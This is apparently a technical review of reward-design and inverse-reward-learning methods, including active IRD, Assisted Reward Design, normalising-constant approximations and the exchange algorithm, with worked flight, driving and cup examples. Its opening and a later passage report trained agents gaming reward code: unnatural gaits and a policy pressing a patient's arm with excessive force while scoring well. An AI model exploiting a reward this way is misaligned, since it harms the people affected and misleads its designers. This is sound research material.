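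Language models now do much of the reward tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains an agent with it and revises the code in a loop. The loop replaces the slider adjustments that Ratner and colleagues wanted to reduce, but someone still has to judge the behaviour. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained agents. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. In the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

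## Asking the designer further questions

The methods so far work with whatever proxies the designer writes. A robot can often learn more if it chooses what to ask her next. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) keep the training environment fixed and ask the designer to pick the best of a small set of rewards. In the method of He and Dragan (2021), the robot instead proposes a new environment, and the designer writes a proxy that works there.

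### What the best flight hides

Mindermann and colleagues explain their idea with an agent that shops for flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (overnight) flight. Her first proxy penalises only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight she doesn't want. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best available. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about red-eyes because they never caused a wrong choice that she noticed. The next time the agent shops, it buys a cheap red-eye that she would have paid to avoid.

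Three flights that fit this story are enough for a calculation.

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Alice's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 |

Suppose Alice has one possible proxy for each flight and β = 1. If she doesn't mind red-eyes, the probability that she writes the proxy that buys the $7 flight is 0.980. If she has a red-eye penalty of 3, the probability is 0.936. The $7 flight is best for her in both cases, so her proxy provides little evidence about red-eyes, and that evidence wrongly favors the hypothesis that she doesn't mind them.

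The robot can learn more by asking Alice to choose between two bad rewards, neither of which she would have written herself. Both give stops a weight of zero. The first penalises only the price and leads the robot to buy the $6 flight. The second also has a red-eye penalty of 3 and leads it to buy the $8 flight. Alice chooses the second, which she would do with probability 0.731 if her red-eye penalty is 3, and with probability 0.119 if it is zero. Her answer therefore raises the odds of a penalty of 3 over no penalty by a factor of about six.

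Mindermann and colleagues also explain the advantage by counting possible answers. If a designer never makes mistakes, a single choice from a list of ten rewards has only ten possible outcomes, but asking her to compare the rewards two at a time can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

### A constant with only a few terms

Let Q be the set of rewards in a query. The likelihood has the same form as in IRD, but its normalising constant runs only over Q:

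P(w̃ | w, Q) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Σ exp(β w·φ̃(v)), summed over the rewards v in Q.

For the flight question, the constant has two terms, one for each reward on offer. These terms give the constant exactly, because Alice could choose only between those two rewards, so there is no need to approximate an integral over everything she could have written. The robot also doesn't have to guess which other proxies she could have written, because it supplies the options itself.

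Computing the averaged features φ̃(v) still requires planning. Before the first question, Mindermann and colleagues draw a pool of rewards at random, plan with each one, and store sample trajectories. All later queries use rewards from this pool, so the robot does no planning while Alice waits. A pool of 100 rewards takes 100 planning runs, however many candidates the robot considers.

Such a small pool can be enough because many rewards produce the same behaviour, so the robot can discard most proxies and still ask about most of the possible behaviours. The pool restricts only the questions, and the belief can still range over any set of candidate rewards. A behaviour missing from the pool made the normalising constant wrong in Sample-Z, but in active IRD it only means that the robot can't ask about that behaviour.

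### Measuring the value of a question

To choose a query, the robot estimates how much it expects to learn from the answer. If D stands for all the earlier queries and answers, the expected information gain is

I(Q) = H[w̃ | Q, D] − E_w H[w̃ | Q, w],

where H is entropy, −Σ p log p, and the expectation averages over the robot's current beliefs about w. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about which reward Alice will pick. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her true weights, which is the part of the uncertainty that comes from her own inconsistency. Without the second term, the robot would be drawn to questions that Alice answers at random. If two rewards buy the same flight, her answer is a coin toss, so the first term is at its maximum of one bit. The second term is one bit too, and the gain is zero.

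Suppose the robot gives equal probability to red-eye penalties of 0 and 3. With β = 1, the gains for the three possible comparisons are as follows.

| Rewards that buy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| the $6 and $8 flights | 0.30 bits |
| the $7 and $8 flights | 0.02 bits |
| the $6 and $7 flights | 0 |

The $6 and $7 flights are both red-eyes, so the red-eye penalty cancels when Alice compares them. The $7 flight is so much better than the $8 one that she would almost certainly choose it whatever she thinks of red-eyes. Only the $6 and $8 flights, the two she doesn't want, are close enough for the penalty to determine her choice between them.

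Checking every combination soon becomes impractical for larger queries, since a pool of 100 rewards contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues start from one random reward and repeatedly add whichever reward increases the information gain most, which takes about 400 evaluations for a set of five. This greedy search can miss the best set, but in their tests it did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

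### Asking about a few weights

Alice may find it hard to choose between rewards that differ on many features at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of question, the feature query. The robot fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set the rest, perhaps by moving sliders and seeing how the behaviour changes.

The fixed weights matter because they determine which behaviours the sliders can reach. Suppose the robot fixes the price weight at −1 and the stops weight at −5, Alice's true values, and asks about red-eyes. The agent buys the $7 flight for any red-eye penalty below 6, so moving the slider between 0 and 6 has no visible effect. Deliberately fixing the stops weight at the wrong value, zero, makes the slider's effect visible, because the agent then switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight when the penalty passes 2.

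The robot selects the free features greedily. It tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent through a differentiable planner, starting from the best of a few random guesses because gradient descent alone often got stuck. It calculates the information gain using only nine values if one weight is free, five per weight if two are free, and three per weight if three are free. Alice can use finer steps when she answers. Even the slowest settings took only a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

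### Tests with simulated answers

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method in two domains in 2018. In the first, an agent chose among 100 flights, each with 20 random features. In the second, an agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 objects, which were either "hot" (worth approaching) or "cold" (worth avoiding). The features were the agent's distances to the objects. Each experiment used one training environment and 100 test environments. After each of 20 queries, the researchers measured the regret of an agent that planned with the posterior's average weights.

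In most of the tests, the robot chose among a million candidate rewards, so the researchers could compute the posterior exactly by listing every candidate, without sampling error from a Markov chain. A program given the true reward answered the questions, making mistakes according to the IRD likelihood with β = 0.5.

The first test compared random queries of different sizes with full IRD, in which the designer chooses from all possible proxies. For this test alone, the researchers reduced the number of candidates to 10,000 so that they could calculate the full constant. Large queries did better on the first question, because choosing from more rewards gets closer to the best behaviour. But small queries overtook full IRD within about five questions. The researchers also ran full IRD 20 times in succession, but small queries still generalised better. Each run was another question about the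 best behaviour, which the robot had mostly worked out already.

Five-reward queries chosen for their information gain did much better than queries chosen at random. The advantage grew over time, probably because a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. For feature queries, optimising both the free features and the fixed weights helped, though optimising only the free features already gave good results.

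These tests favour the method partly because the inference used β = 0.5, the simulated designer's exact reliability. Nobody would know this number for a real person, and Mindermann and colleagues warn that it may need tuning, because too high a value makes the inference overfit the designer's answers and too low a value makes it learn too little from them.

The true reward was also always on the robot's list of candidates. Mindermann and colleagues report that their method often recovers it completely, but with 20 features, a million candidates are about as sparse as a grid with two values per weight. Identifying the true reward among them takes about 20 bits of information. An answer to a two-reward query provides at most one bit and an answer to a five-reward query at most 2.3, so 20 well-chosen questions can be enough. If the weights were continuous, the robot could only narrow the range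 of possible values.

### Quadratic preferences and linear questions

Designers find it easier to think about a few meaningful features than about a complicated reward, so Mindermann and colleagues tested whether simple questions can reveal complicated preferences. They made the true reward quadratic, so it also depended on products of features. With 20 features, there are 190 products of different pairs. They still asked only about linear proxies.

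This is possible because the proxy and the true reward play different roles in the likelihood. The proxy only has to produce behaviour, which the candidate reward then evaluates. The candidate reward can use any formula, provided the robot has stored enough about the trajectories. The averages of the original features are no longer enough by themselves, but they are enough when combined with the averages of the features' squares and products.

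When the inference allowed for quadratic rewards, feature queries worked well, outperforming random feature queries and repeated full IRD. When the inference wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the robot was confident but wrong, with low posterior entropy and high regret.

In the flight example, suppose Alice would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye with a layover but only $1 to avoid a nonstop one. Both flights in the most informative comparison have layovers, so she picks the $8 flight, and similar questions make the robot increasingly sure that her red-eye penalty is 3. It then pays $2 extra to avoid a nonstop red-eye, $1 more than avoiding it is worth to her. More questions about flights with layovers would make the robot more confident without correcting the error. Low entropy therefore means only that the robot has settled on one of its candidates, so it is not a safe signal to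 stop asking questions.

### Can people answer the questions?

Mindermann and colleagues suggest that people choose more accurately from a small set of rewards than from a large space of them, but they did not test any human designers. When they compared query sizes, larger sets reduced regret faster, but they assumed that larger sets do not make answers worse, which they call unrealistic.

Later evidence suggests that even small sets can be difficult. In a user study from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose which reward function would train the better policy. They succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The success rate rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with known preferences, and to 95% when a visualisation was added. No such score would be available in the flight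 example, because computing it requires the preferences the robot is trying to learn.

Mindermann and colleagues designed their queries so that Alice could ignore the weights and compare the resulting behaviour. That should help when the important differences are visible, as the price and times of a flight are, but it helps less when they are not. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people rated task completion from video. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for assistive tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. In one assistive task, scratching an itch, a policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though the robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force. Contact force is hard to see in a video.

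### Letting the machine propose environments

He and Dragan observe that designers write a reward, run into an environment where it fails, and then revise it. In their method, Assisted Reward Design, the machine looks for such environments before the robot is deployed. Each round has five steps.

1. The designer writes a proxy for the latest environment, or revises one proxy to suit all the environments so far.
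2. The machine updates its beliefs about the true weights.
3. It draws a set of candidate environments at random from a large collection.
4. For each candidate, it estimates how much the designer's next proxy would reduce the entropy of its beliefs.
5. It proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction.

This expected reduction always equals the information gain for a query. Mindermann and colleagues calculate how much knowing the true weights would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the answer, while He and Dragan calculate how much knowing the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the true weights. Planning several questions ahead could work even better, but both methods evaluate only the next one.

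### The particle filter

He and Dragan represent beliefs with a particle filter, a collection of candidate weights in which likelier values appear more often. After each proxy, the filter scores every candidate by its likelihood and draws a new collection in proportion to the scores.

In Alice's second environment, grass penalties of 0.10, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.80 had likelihoods of 2.50, 2.23, 0.13 and about zero. If the filter starts with 125 particles at each value, resampling leaves about 257, 229, 13 and none. This is quick and works for beliefs of any shape. But resampling only copies existing particles, and the published algorithm has no step that moves them. If Alice's proxy was a mistake and the true penalty is 0.80, no later evidence can restore that value. The driving rewards have six weights, and 500 particles are equivalent to a grid with fewer than three values per weight, so the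 filter may never have contained a close match to the true weights.

The designer can add a feature partway through. The machine then goes back to the earlier environments, counts the new feature in the behaviour that each earlier proxy produced, and recomputes the posterior from the beginning with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

### Two shortcuts

Because the designer can write any proxy, the normalising constant is again an integral, which He and Dragan estimate from sampled rewards, as in Sample-Z. Sample-Z also adds a term for the candidate's own best behaviour, which requires planning with every candidate. He and Dragan found this too slow, so for their extra term they evaluate the candidate on the behaviour they have already computed for the designer's proxy. The term is therefore exp(β w·φ̃), the same as the numerator.

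This keeps every estimated likelihood below one, but an estimate can still be far too high if the sample contains no behaviour that scores well under that candidate, as happened in the two-path world. A larger and more varied sample makes such errors less likely.

In their second shortcut, He and Dragan assume that the designer's next proxy will equal the true reward, w̃ = w*, for whichever weights they are currently treating as true. To calculate the information gain exactly, the machine would have to simulate all the proxies she might write in each candidate environment, including bad ones. They report that the shortcut works well in practice.

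The machine still allows for mistakes when it interprets the imagined proxy, so an environment where little is at stake offers little information. But it ignores the chance that the designer makes a mistake and misleads it. For the $6 and $8 flights, the same shortcut would estimate a gain of 0.32 bits instead of 0.30. This difference is small, but the shortcut could change the ranking of environments if some are much harder to write rewards for than others.

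Even with these shortcuts, a round with 500 particles and 64 candidate environments requires solving 32,000 planning problems. He and Dragan solved them in batches at about 158 per second, and a proposal took four minutes. Solving them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. The batches relied on a simple car model that their planner could differentiate, and many robots don't have such a model.

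### The driving tests

The task was to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The machine could choose among 274,000 development environments, which differed in where the cars and cones started. A separate set of 91,000 environments, with the cars closer together, represented deployment. He and Dragan compared the information-gain method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most difficult ones, where difficulty was measured by how close the cars and cones were.

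In simulation, a program with a known true reward acted as the designer for nine rounds. The information-gain method led to lower regret in the deployment environments than either alternative, and lower regret than using the designer's latest proxy as written (p < 0.05). This held whether the designer wrote a new proxy for each environment or revised a single one.

The inference in these tests assumed a much more reliable designer than the simulated one. It used β = 1, while the simulated designer's β was 0.1 divided by the number of environments, to keep her proxies noisy as environments were added. With five environments, her β was 0.02, a fiftieth of the assumed value. This mismatch makes the result more convincing than a test with a perfectly matched model, at least for this kind of error.

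The robot's current beliefs also tended to produce bad driving in the proposed environments, although the method doesn't search for failures directly. In one example the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, which the difficulty measure would have ranked as easy. It makes sense that informative environments often expose failures, because the designer's answer can distinguish between plausible rewards only where they lead to different driving, and there at most some of them can be right.

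The study with robotics experts had 14 participants from He and Dragan's own institution, who were given ten minutes to get used to the features. It produced 36 reward designs, from four rounds, three ways of choosing environments and three random starting points, but the paper doesn't explain how these were divided among the experts. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, from collisions to uncomfortable acceleration, instead of measuring regret.

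The rewards from the information-gain method caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the driving worse in the environments it proposed than in those chosen for difficulty, which suggests that it found more useful test cases. He and Dragan show these results in charts but do not give the averages or a significance test in the text, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

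They also considered searching for violations directly, which is common in industry. Some of the environments the experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violation, including three in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. This is a good argument against using violations to choose environments, but it also means that the violation count is an incomplete measure of how good the final rewards were.

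### New options or new environments

The main difference between the two methods appears when a feature is missing from training. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava weight cancels from the likelihood of every query, just as it did for a single proxy, so asking more questions in that environment doesn't help. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest designing new environments to address it.

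New environments can also reveal much of what new options would. If the $7 flight sold out, the $8 flight would be Alice's best remaining choice, and an ordinary proxy for that market would show that she minds red-eyes. A machine that can change environments freely can therefore turn any comparison between poor options into a choice of the best one. Small queries are useful when the machine can't do this, or when the designer would take much longer to write a new proxy than to pick from a list.

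However, a new environment can reveal the lava weight only if someone has included lava among the environments that the machine can propose. He and Dragan write that their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet in deployment. In their driving tests, cars and cones appeared in both development and deployment. The machine can find surprising arrangements of known things, but that alone wouldn't correct Alice's original oversight, which was not thinking of lava at all.

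*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* tries to fill this gap with environments that the robot encounters in use. It collects them in batches and asks the same query separately in each environment of a batch. In simulations from 2023, active IRD in a single environment came close to optimal performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. With batches, the method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. When each of six batches introduced new features, it needed about 40 answers. These results come from one small gridworld with simulated answers, but they are consistent with the formula, in which variety among the environments matters more than the number of questions in any one of them. The method also plans cautiously because the robot still encounters each new feature before anyone has told it the feature's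 value.

### Later work on choosing environments

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this point mathematically for demonstrations. The learner chooses among environments that share a reward but differ in how actions lead to new states, and an expert demonstrates in the chosen one. Villin and colleagues use a curvature, much like the one that was zero for lava in MaxEnt-Z, to measure how informative an environment is about each direction in the space of weights. If the curvature along a direction is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the weight along that direction.

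Their algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses the one that can still provide the most information. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst-case regret across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the set, there is an additional error that more demonstrations don't reduce. It depends on the directions that none of the available environments covers.

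Villin and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert in 100 random mazes. When the learner chose informative mazes from the start, it reached the same regret after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it cycled through the mazes. Adding the first phase that the proof requires slowed the method, which then caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are worth the same to her. As with Alice's $6 and $8 flights, a situation with no good outcome can be more informative than one with an obvious best choice.

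*CRED* combines the two kinds of question by choosing both an environment and a pair of trajectories to compare in it. It samples several weights from the current belief distribution, finds the best trajectory for each, and selects the pair with the largest expected information gain. An outer search looks for the environment where that gain is highest. In three simulated domains, the learned rewards had final correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true ones. Removing either the choice of environment or the sampling of weights made learning slower or less accurate.

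Unlike Mindermann and colleagues' method, CRED was also tested on people. Each of 25 participants answered six questions per task and method. In a task with a robot arm above a table, the median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, but the difference was not significant. In a navigation task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. Participants also found CRED's questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for random trajectories. This supports Mindermann and colleagues' claim, which they did not test, that people find a trajectory easier to judge when it is the best one for some reward. The instructions told participants what to avoid (electronics on the table, asphalt on the road), so they didn't have to work out their own preferences before answering.

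## Learning from demonstrations when the normalising constant is unknown

When the robot lists the designer's options, the normalising constant is a short sum. A person who demonstrates a task chooses among all the trajectories she could have produced, and for a robot arm these form a continuous space. If R(ξ; w) is the reward of trajectory ξ under candidate weights w, the likelihood of one demonstration is

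P(ξ | w) = exp(β R(ξ; w)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ′; w)) dξ′.

Soft value iteration can compute the normalising constant in a small gridworld, but it isn't practical for the continuous motions of a robot arm. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) compares four ways of dealing with the constant. A robot can ignore it, average over sampled trajectories, use the reward of the best trajectory, or set up the calculation so that the constant cancels.

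### When ignoring the constant is safe

Their running example is a robot learning what angle to hold a cup at. The angle s runs from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and each demonstration is a single angle. The human wants the cup either horizontal, with reward −5(s + 1), or vertical, with reward s − π/2. The two reward functions have equal prior probability.

Suppose the human holds the cup horizontal. This angle has a reward of −5 under the horizontal candidate, even though it is the best angle for someone who wants the cup horizontal. Under the vertical candidate it is the worst angle, but its reward is −1.57. A robot that ignores Z(w) compares only these two rewards and concludes that the human wants the cup vertical. It would reach the same conclusion from any other angle, because every angle has a lower reward under the horizontal candidate than under the vertical one.

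The table gives the probability that the robot assigns to "horizontal" after this demonstration. The last column replaces Z(w) with its largest term.

| β | Exact | Constant ignored | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.153 | 0.687 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.031 | 0.828 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | 0.9996 |

Hoegerman and Losey's first proposition is that a robot can ignore the normalising constant if it is the same for all candidate weights, since it then cancels in Bayes' rule. Their second proposition is that, for linear rewards with weight vectors of length one, this requires the feature counts of the possible trajectories to form a sphere centred at zero.

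The distribution of feature counts needs to look the same from every direction, so the sphere condition isn't quite right. A uniformly filled disc would also work, and a sphere would fail if most trajectories lay on one side of it. The practical conclusion still holds, because real features rarely have this symmetry. Distances and heights, for example, are never negative, so their counts can't be centred at zero unless someone shifts them.

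### Sampling trajectories or using the best one

The sampling treatment draws N trajectories uniformly and averages their exponentiated rewards:

Z_mean(w) = (1/N) Σ exp(β R(ξ_i; w)).

This takes less computation than sampling proxies, because the robot only has to evaluate each trajectory and doesn't have to plan. But it has to know which trajectories are possible. With enough samples, the error in the cup example disappears.

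The number of samples required grows with β. At β = 5, someone who wants the cup horizontal usually holds it within about 0.04 radians of horizontal, which is 2.5% of the range. A random sample of ten angles misses that region 77% of the time. When it does, the estimated constant for the horizontal candidate is usually much too small. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) addresses a similar problem by weighting each observed trajectory's contribution to the constant, but it estimates a single cost function, not a posterior.

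The maximum treatment uses only the best trajectory:

Z_max(w) = max over ξ of exp(β R(ξ; w)).

Hoegerman and Losey's third proposition is that the error from this substitution goes to zero as β grows, because the best trajectory dominates the integral. Their fourth is that the maximum is at least as accurate as sampling in this limit, since a finite sample can miss the best trajectory. In 100 runs of the cup example with ten sampled angles each, sampling was more accurate at low β and the maximum at high β. The β at which the maximum becomes more accurate depends on the problem.

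The third proposition needs a qualification in continuous spaces. Its proof replaces the integral with a finite sum in which one trajectory is strictly best, but the integral also depends on the width of the region around the best trajectory. Moving away from the best angle reduces the reward five times as much under the horizontal candidate as under the vertical one, so the region of good angles is only a fifth as wide. Replacing the integral with its maximum leaves out this factor of five, however large β is.

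As β grows, the omission stops mattering for most angles, because the evidence for one candidate becomes overwhelming. But if the human holds the cup at π/12 (15 degrees), the two candidates have equal scores under the maximum treatment, so the robot assigns each a probability of 0.5 at every β, while the exact probability of "horizontal" approaches 0.833. The average error still goes to zero because a careful human will rarely demonstrate such an ambiguous angle.

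Hoegerman and Losey classify IRD as a sampling method, but Sample-Z combines the two treatments because it uses the sampled terms plus the candidate's own behaviour, which is the best or nearly the best.

### Making the constant cancel

The fourth treatment, the exchange algorithm, avoids estimating Z(w) by adding simulated data to each step of a Markov chain. Murray and colleagues introduced it in 2006. For a single demonstration ξ and a symmetric rule for proposing moves, it works as follows.

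1. Start from the current weights w and propose new weights w′.
2. Draw an auxiliary trajectory η from P(η | w′), as if a human with weights w′ had given a demonstration.
3. Calculate the ratio

[exp(β R(ξ; w′)) P(w′) / exp(β R(ξ; w)) P(w)] × [exp(β R(η; w)) / exp(β R(η; w′))].

4. Move to w′ with probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above one. Otherwise stay at w.

An ordinary Metropolis–Hastings step would have Z(w)/Z(w′) in place of the second bracket. The average of the second bracket over all possible η is

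Σ [exp(β R(η; w′)) / Z(w′)] × [exp(β R(η; w)) / exp(β R(η; w′))] = Z(w)/Z(w′),

with an integral instead of the sum if trajectories are continuous. So the auxiliary trajectory provides an estimate of the missing ratio that is correct on average.

Murray and colleagues prove that a Markov chain using this estimate of the ratio converges to the right posterior. This needs proof because the acceptance rule caps the ratio at one, so an estimate that is correct on average doesn't guarantee convergence to the right posterior. Once the chain has reached the posterior, it moves from w to w′ through any given auxiliary trajectory η as often as it moves from w′ to w through the same η. Both frequencies contain the same factor, 1/(Z(w)Z(w′)), so neither constant has to be known.

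Suppose Alice demonstrates path A in the two-path world, β = 1, and the only candidates are a = (1, −1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 0). The likelihoods are 0.881 and 0.5, so the chain should spend 1.76 times as long at a as at c.

When the chain proposes a move from c to a, the ratio is 1 if the auxiliary trajectory is path A and 7.4 if it is path B, so the chain always moves. When it proposes a move from a to c, the auxiliary trajectory comes from c and is equally likely to be either path. Path A gives a ratio of 1 and path B a ratio of 0.135, so the chain moves with probability 0.568. The chain therefore spends 1/0.568 = 1.76 times as long at a as at c, which is exactly the correct ratio, and the calculation never used a normalising constant.

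### The inner sampler

Step 2 requires an exact draw from P(η | w′), which is usually the hardest part. In a small gridworld, soft value iteration makes exact draws possible, but it also computes the normalising constant, so the robot would not need the exchange algorithm. For a robot arm's motions, exact draws are generally infeasible.

Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Liang proposed in 2010, replaces the exact draw with the last state of a second Markov chain. The main chain, over weights, is the outer sampler, and the second chain, over trajectories, is the inner sampler. In Hoegerman and Losey's version, the inner sampler works as follows.

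1. Start from one of the human's demonstrations.
2. Change the trajectory slightly.
3. Keep the change with probability exp(β × the change in reward under w′), or with certainty if the reward rises.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m rounds and return the final trajectory as η.

The weights stay at w′ throughout, so Z(w′) cancels from every inner step in the ordinary way.

Park and Haran (2017), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, found this method simpler to implement and more computationally efficient than the other algorithms they compared. However, the outer chain doesn't converge to the exact posterior for a fixed m. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, explain that the theory requires both chains to become long together, which is impractical. The usual tests of convergence don't apply either.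 *Bayesian inference for the automultinomial model with an application to landcover data* (2026) therefore treats the choice of m as critical to both accuracy and speed.

The problem with making m too small is clearest when m = 0. With one demonstration, the inner sampler then returns the demonstration itself, so η = ξ. The reward terms in the acceptance ratio cancel, leaving only P(w′)/P(w), so the outer chain samples from the prior and the demonstration has no effect. A short inner chain that stays near the demonstration will tend to have a milder version of the same problem.

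### One auxiliary trajectory for several demonstrations

With K independent demonstrations, the likelihood contains Z(w)^K, so the exchange algorithm needs K independent auxiliary trajectories drawn from P(η | w′). In an example with N observations, Murray and colleagues likewise use N exact draws. Hoegerman and Losey's published algorithm instead draws one trajectory and uses it K times, raising the second bracket to the power K.

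The result is no longer exact, even with an exact auxiliary draw, although the constants appear to cancel in their algebra. The average of a K-th power is generally larger than the K-th power of the average, so the bracket is a biased estimate of (Z(w)/Z(w′))^K. The proof of Murray and colleagues also does not apply, because the probability of drawing η once is P(η | w′), not P(η | w′)^K.

The two-path world shows how large the error can be. Suppose Alice demonstrates path A three times. The correct ratio of a to c is then 1.76³, or 5.47. With three independent auxiliary trajectories, the chain still always moves from c to a and moves back with probability 0.568³ = 0.183, which gives the correct ratio. With one trajectory used three times, the chain moves back whenever that trajectory is path A, which happens half the time, and almost never otherwise. The probability of moving back is therefore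 0.501, and the ratio is only 2.00. Further demonstrations of path A would not raise this ratio above 2, while the correct ratio would keep growing.

The error is large in this example because the chain jumps directly between two distant candidates. Hoegerman and Losey propose new weights near the current ones, which reduces the error. If the chain goes from c to a in ten equal steps, reusing one trajectory gives a ratio of 4.4, and in a hundred steps it gives 5.3. The error disappears as the step size approaches zero. But the steps must get smaller as K grows, and a chain with small steps takes longer to explore the posterior. Drawing K trajectories would be safer when simulating them takes little compute.

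*A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) describes a generalised exchange algorithm that draws several trajectories and averages their estimates of Z(w)/Z(w′) to reduce the noise. K demonstrations still need K separate draws, whose brackets have to be multiplied rather than averaged.

### Simulated demonstrations

Hoegerman and Losey tested the four treatments on three simulated tasks, each with two features. In Push, the reward weighed how far the robot pushed a box against how far the robot travelled. In Close, it weighed the angle of a door against the height of the robot's hand. In Pour, it weighed the distance travelled against keeping a cup upright.

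For each task, 100 simulated humans with randomly chosen weights each gave three independent demonstrations. The researchers ran the tests with noisy humans (β = 5) and consistent ones (β = 25). In preliminary runs, humans with β below 5 behaved almost at random, and those with β above 25 always chose the best trajectory. The error was the distance between the true weights and the mean of the robot's estimates.

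Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in every task at both values of β, and ignoring the constant had the highest. For Push at β = 5, the paper reports these tests:

| Double Metropolis–Hastings against | Test |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the constant | t(99) = 7.8, p < .001 |
| Sampling | t(99) = 3.0, p < .05 |
| Maximum | t(99) = 3.7, p < .001 |

With 100 pairs, a t of 3.0 means that the average advantage over sampling was about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual differences. The advantage was fairly reliable but modest, and sampling must have done better for a good number of the simulated humans. These results, which come from the algorithm that reuses its auxiliary trajectory, show that the approximation can work well with three demonstrations. They don't cover much larger numbers, such as thirty.

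The simulated humans followed the same noisily rational model that the robot used for inference. The tests therefore compare approximations to the normalising constant, but do not show whether the model describes people.

### Corrections from real people

In the user study, ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, physically corrected a robot arm. They worked on three tasks with three or four features each, and gave corrections for three sets of weights per task. As in Ratner and colleagues' experiments, participants first saw the behaviour they were supposed to teach.

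Corrections raise a further problem, because a person often fixes what was wrong with her previous correction. Hoegerman and Losey therefore compared a model in which corrections are independent with one that scores the whole sequence D at once. A possible score is

R(D; w) = Σ [R(ξ_i; w) − ‖ξ_i − ξ_{i−1}‖²],

where the sum starts from the second trajectory and the last term penalises large changes between successive corrections. The normalising constant then integrates over all possible sequences. In this model the whole sequence is one observation, so one auxiliary sequence is all the exchange algorithm needs, and the problem with reusing a single trajectory does not arise.

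The model with connected corrections led to lower error (F(1,29) = 10.1). The paper reports p < .001, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .0035. The 29 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated ten people on three tasks as 30 separate cases, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

Within this model, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and lower regret than each of the other treatments (p < .001). The regret result is more useful because it means the better estimates also led to better motions. But with ten participants from one university, the study provides only preliminary evidence about people in general.

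### What this would cost for a written proxy

Hoegerman and Losey apply the method only to trajectories, but it could also work for IRD. The observation would then be Alice's proxy w̃, and the auxiliary variable would be another proxy v, drawn from those that a designer with true weights w′ might have written. For a symmetric proposal, the acceptance ratio is

exp(β (w′ − w)·(φ̃ − φ̃(v))) × P(w′)/P(w).

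The robot draws a new v at every step, so it avoids the lasting errors of a fixed pool, and the weights of features absent from training still cancel.

The inner sampler is slow because every new proxy it proposes requires a planning run. An outer chain of 10,000 steps with 100 inner steps each requires a million planning runs, compared with 11,001 for Sample-Z with a pool of 1,000. The inner steps must also run in order, so the robot can't plan for them all in one batch. He and Dragan's driving planner produced about 2.5 plans per second without batching, and at that speed a million runs would take about four and a half days.

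Double Metropolis–Hastings adds much less computation time for demonstrations, because an inner step only evaluates a trajectory. In the cup example, it took 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of outer steps. But evaluating a cup angle takes almost no time. If each trajectory requires a physics simulation, simulating a million of them could take far longer than simulating the thousand or so in a fixed sample.

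### Estimating the likelihood from known rewards

All four approaches start from the exponential formula. *KD-BIRL* (kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning; Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the likelihood from examples. It is meant for new tasks with few demonstrations, when there are plenty from earlier tasks with known rewards. In a hospital, for instance, clinical notes may record the goal of past treatments.

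Each training example consists of a state and action, x_j, and the weights w_j that the expert was optimising for. The estimated likelihood of a new state and action x is

P̂(x | w) = Σ K(x, x_j) K′(w, w_j) / Σ K′(w, w_j),

where both sums run over the training examples. The kernels K and K′ measure similarity, and their values are highest when the two things they compare are identical. The formula gives the most weight to experts whose rewards were close to w, then measures how often those experts did something close to x. It requires neither planning nor an integral over trajectories, so each step of a Markov chain is cheap.

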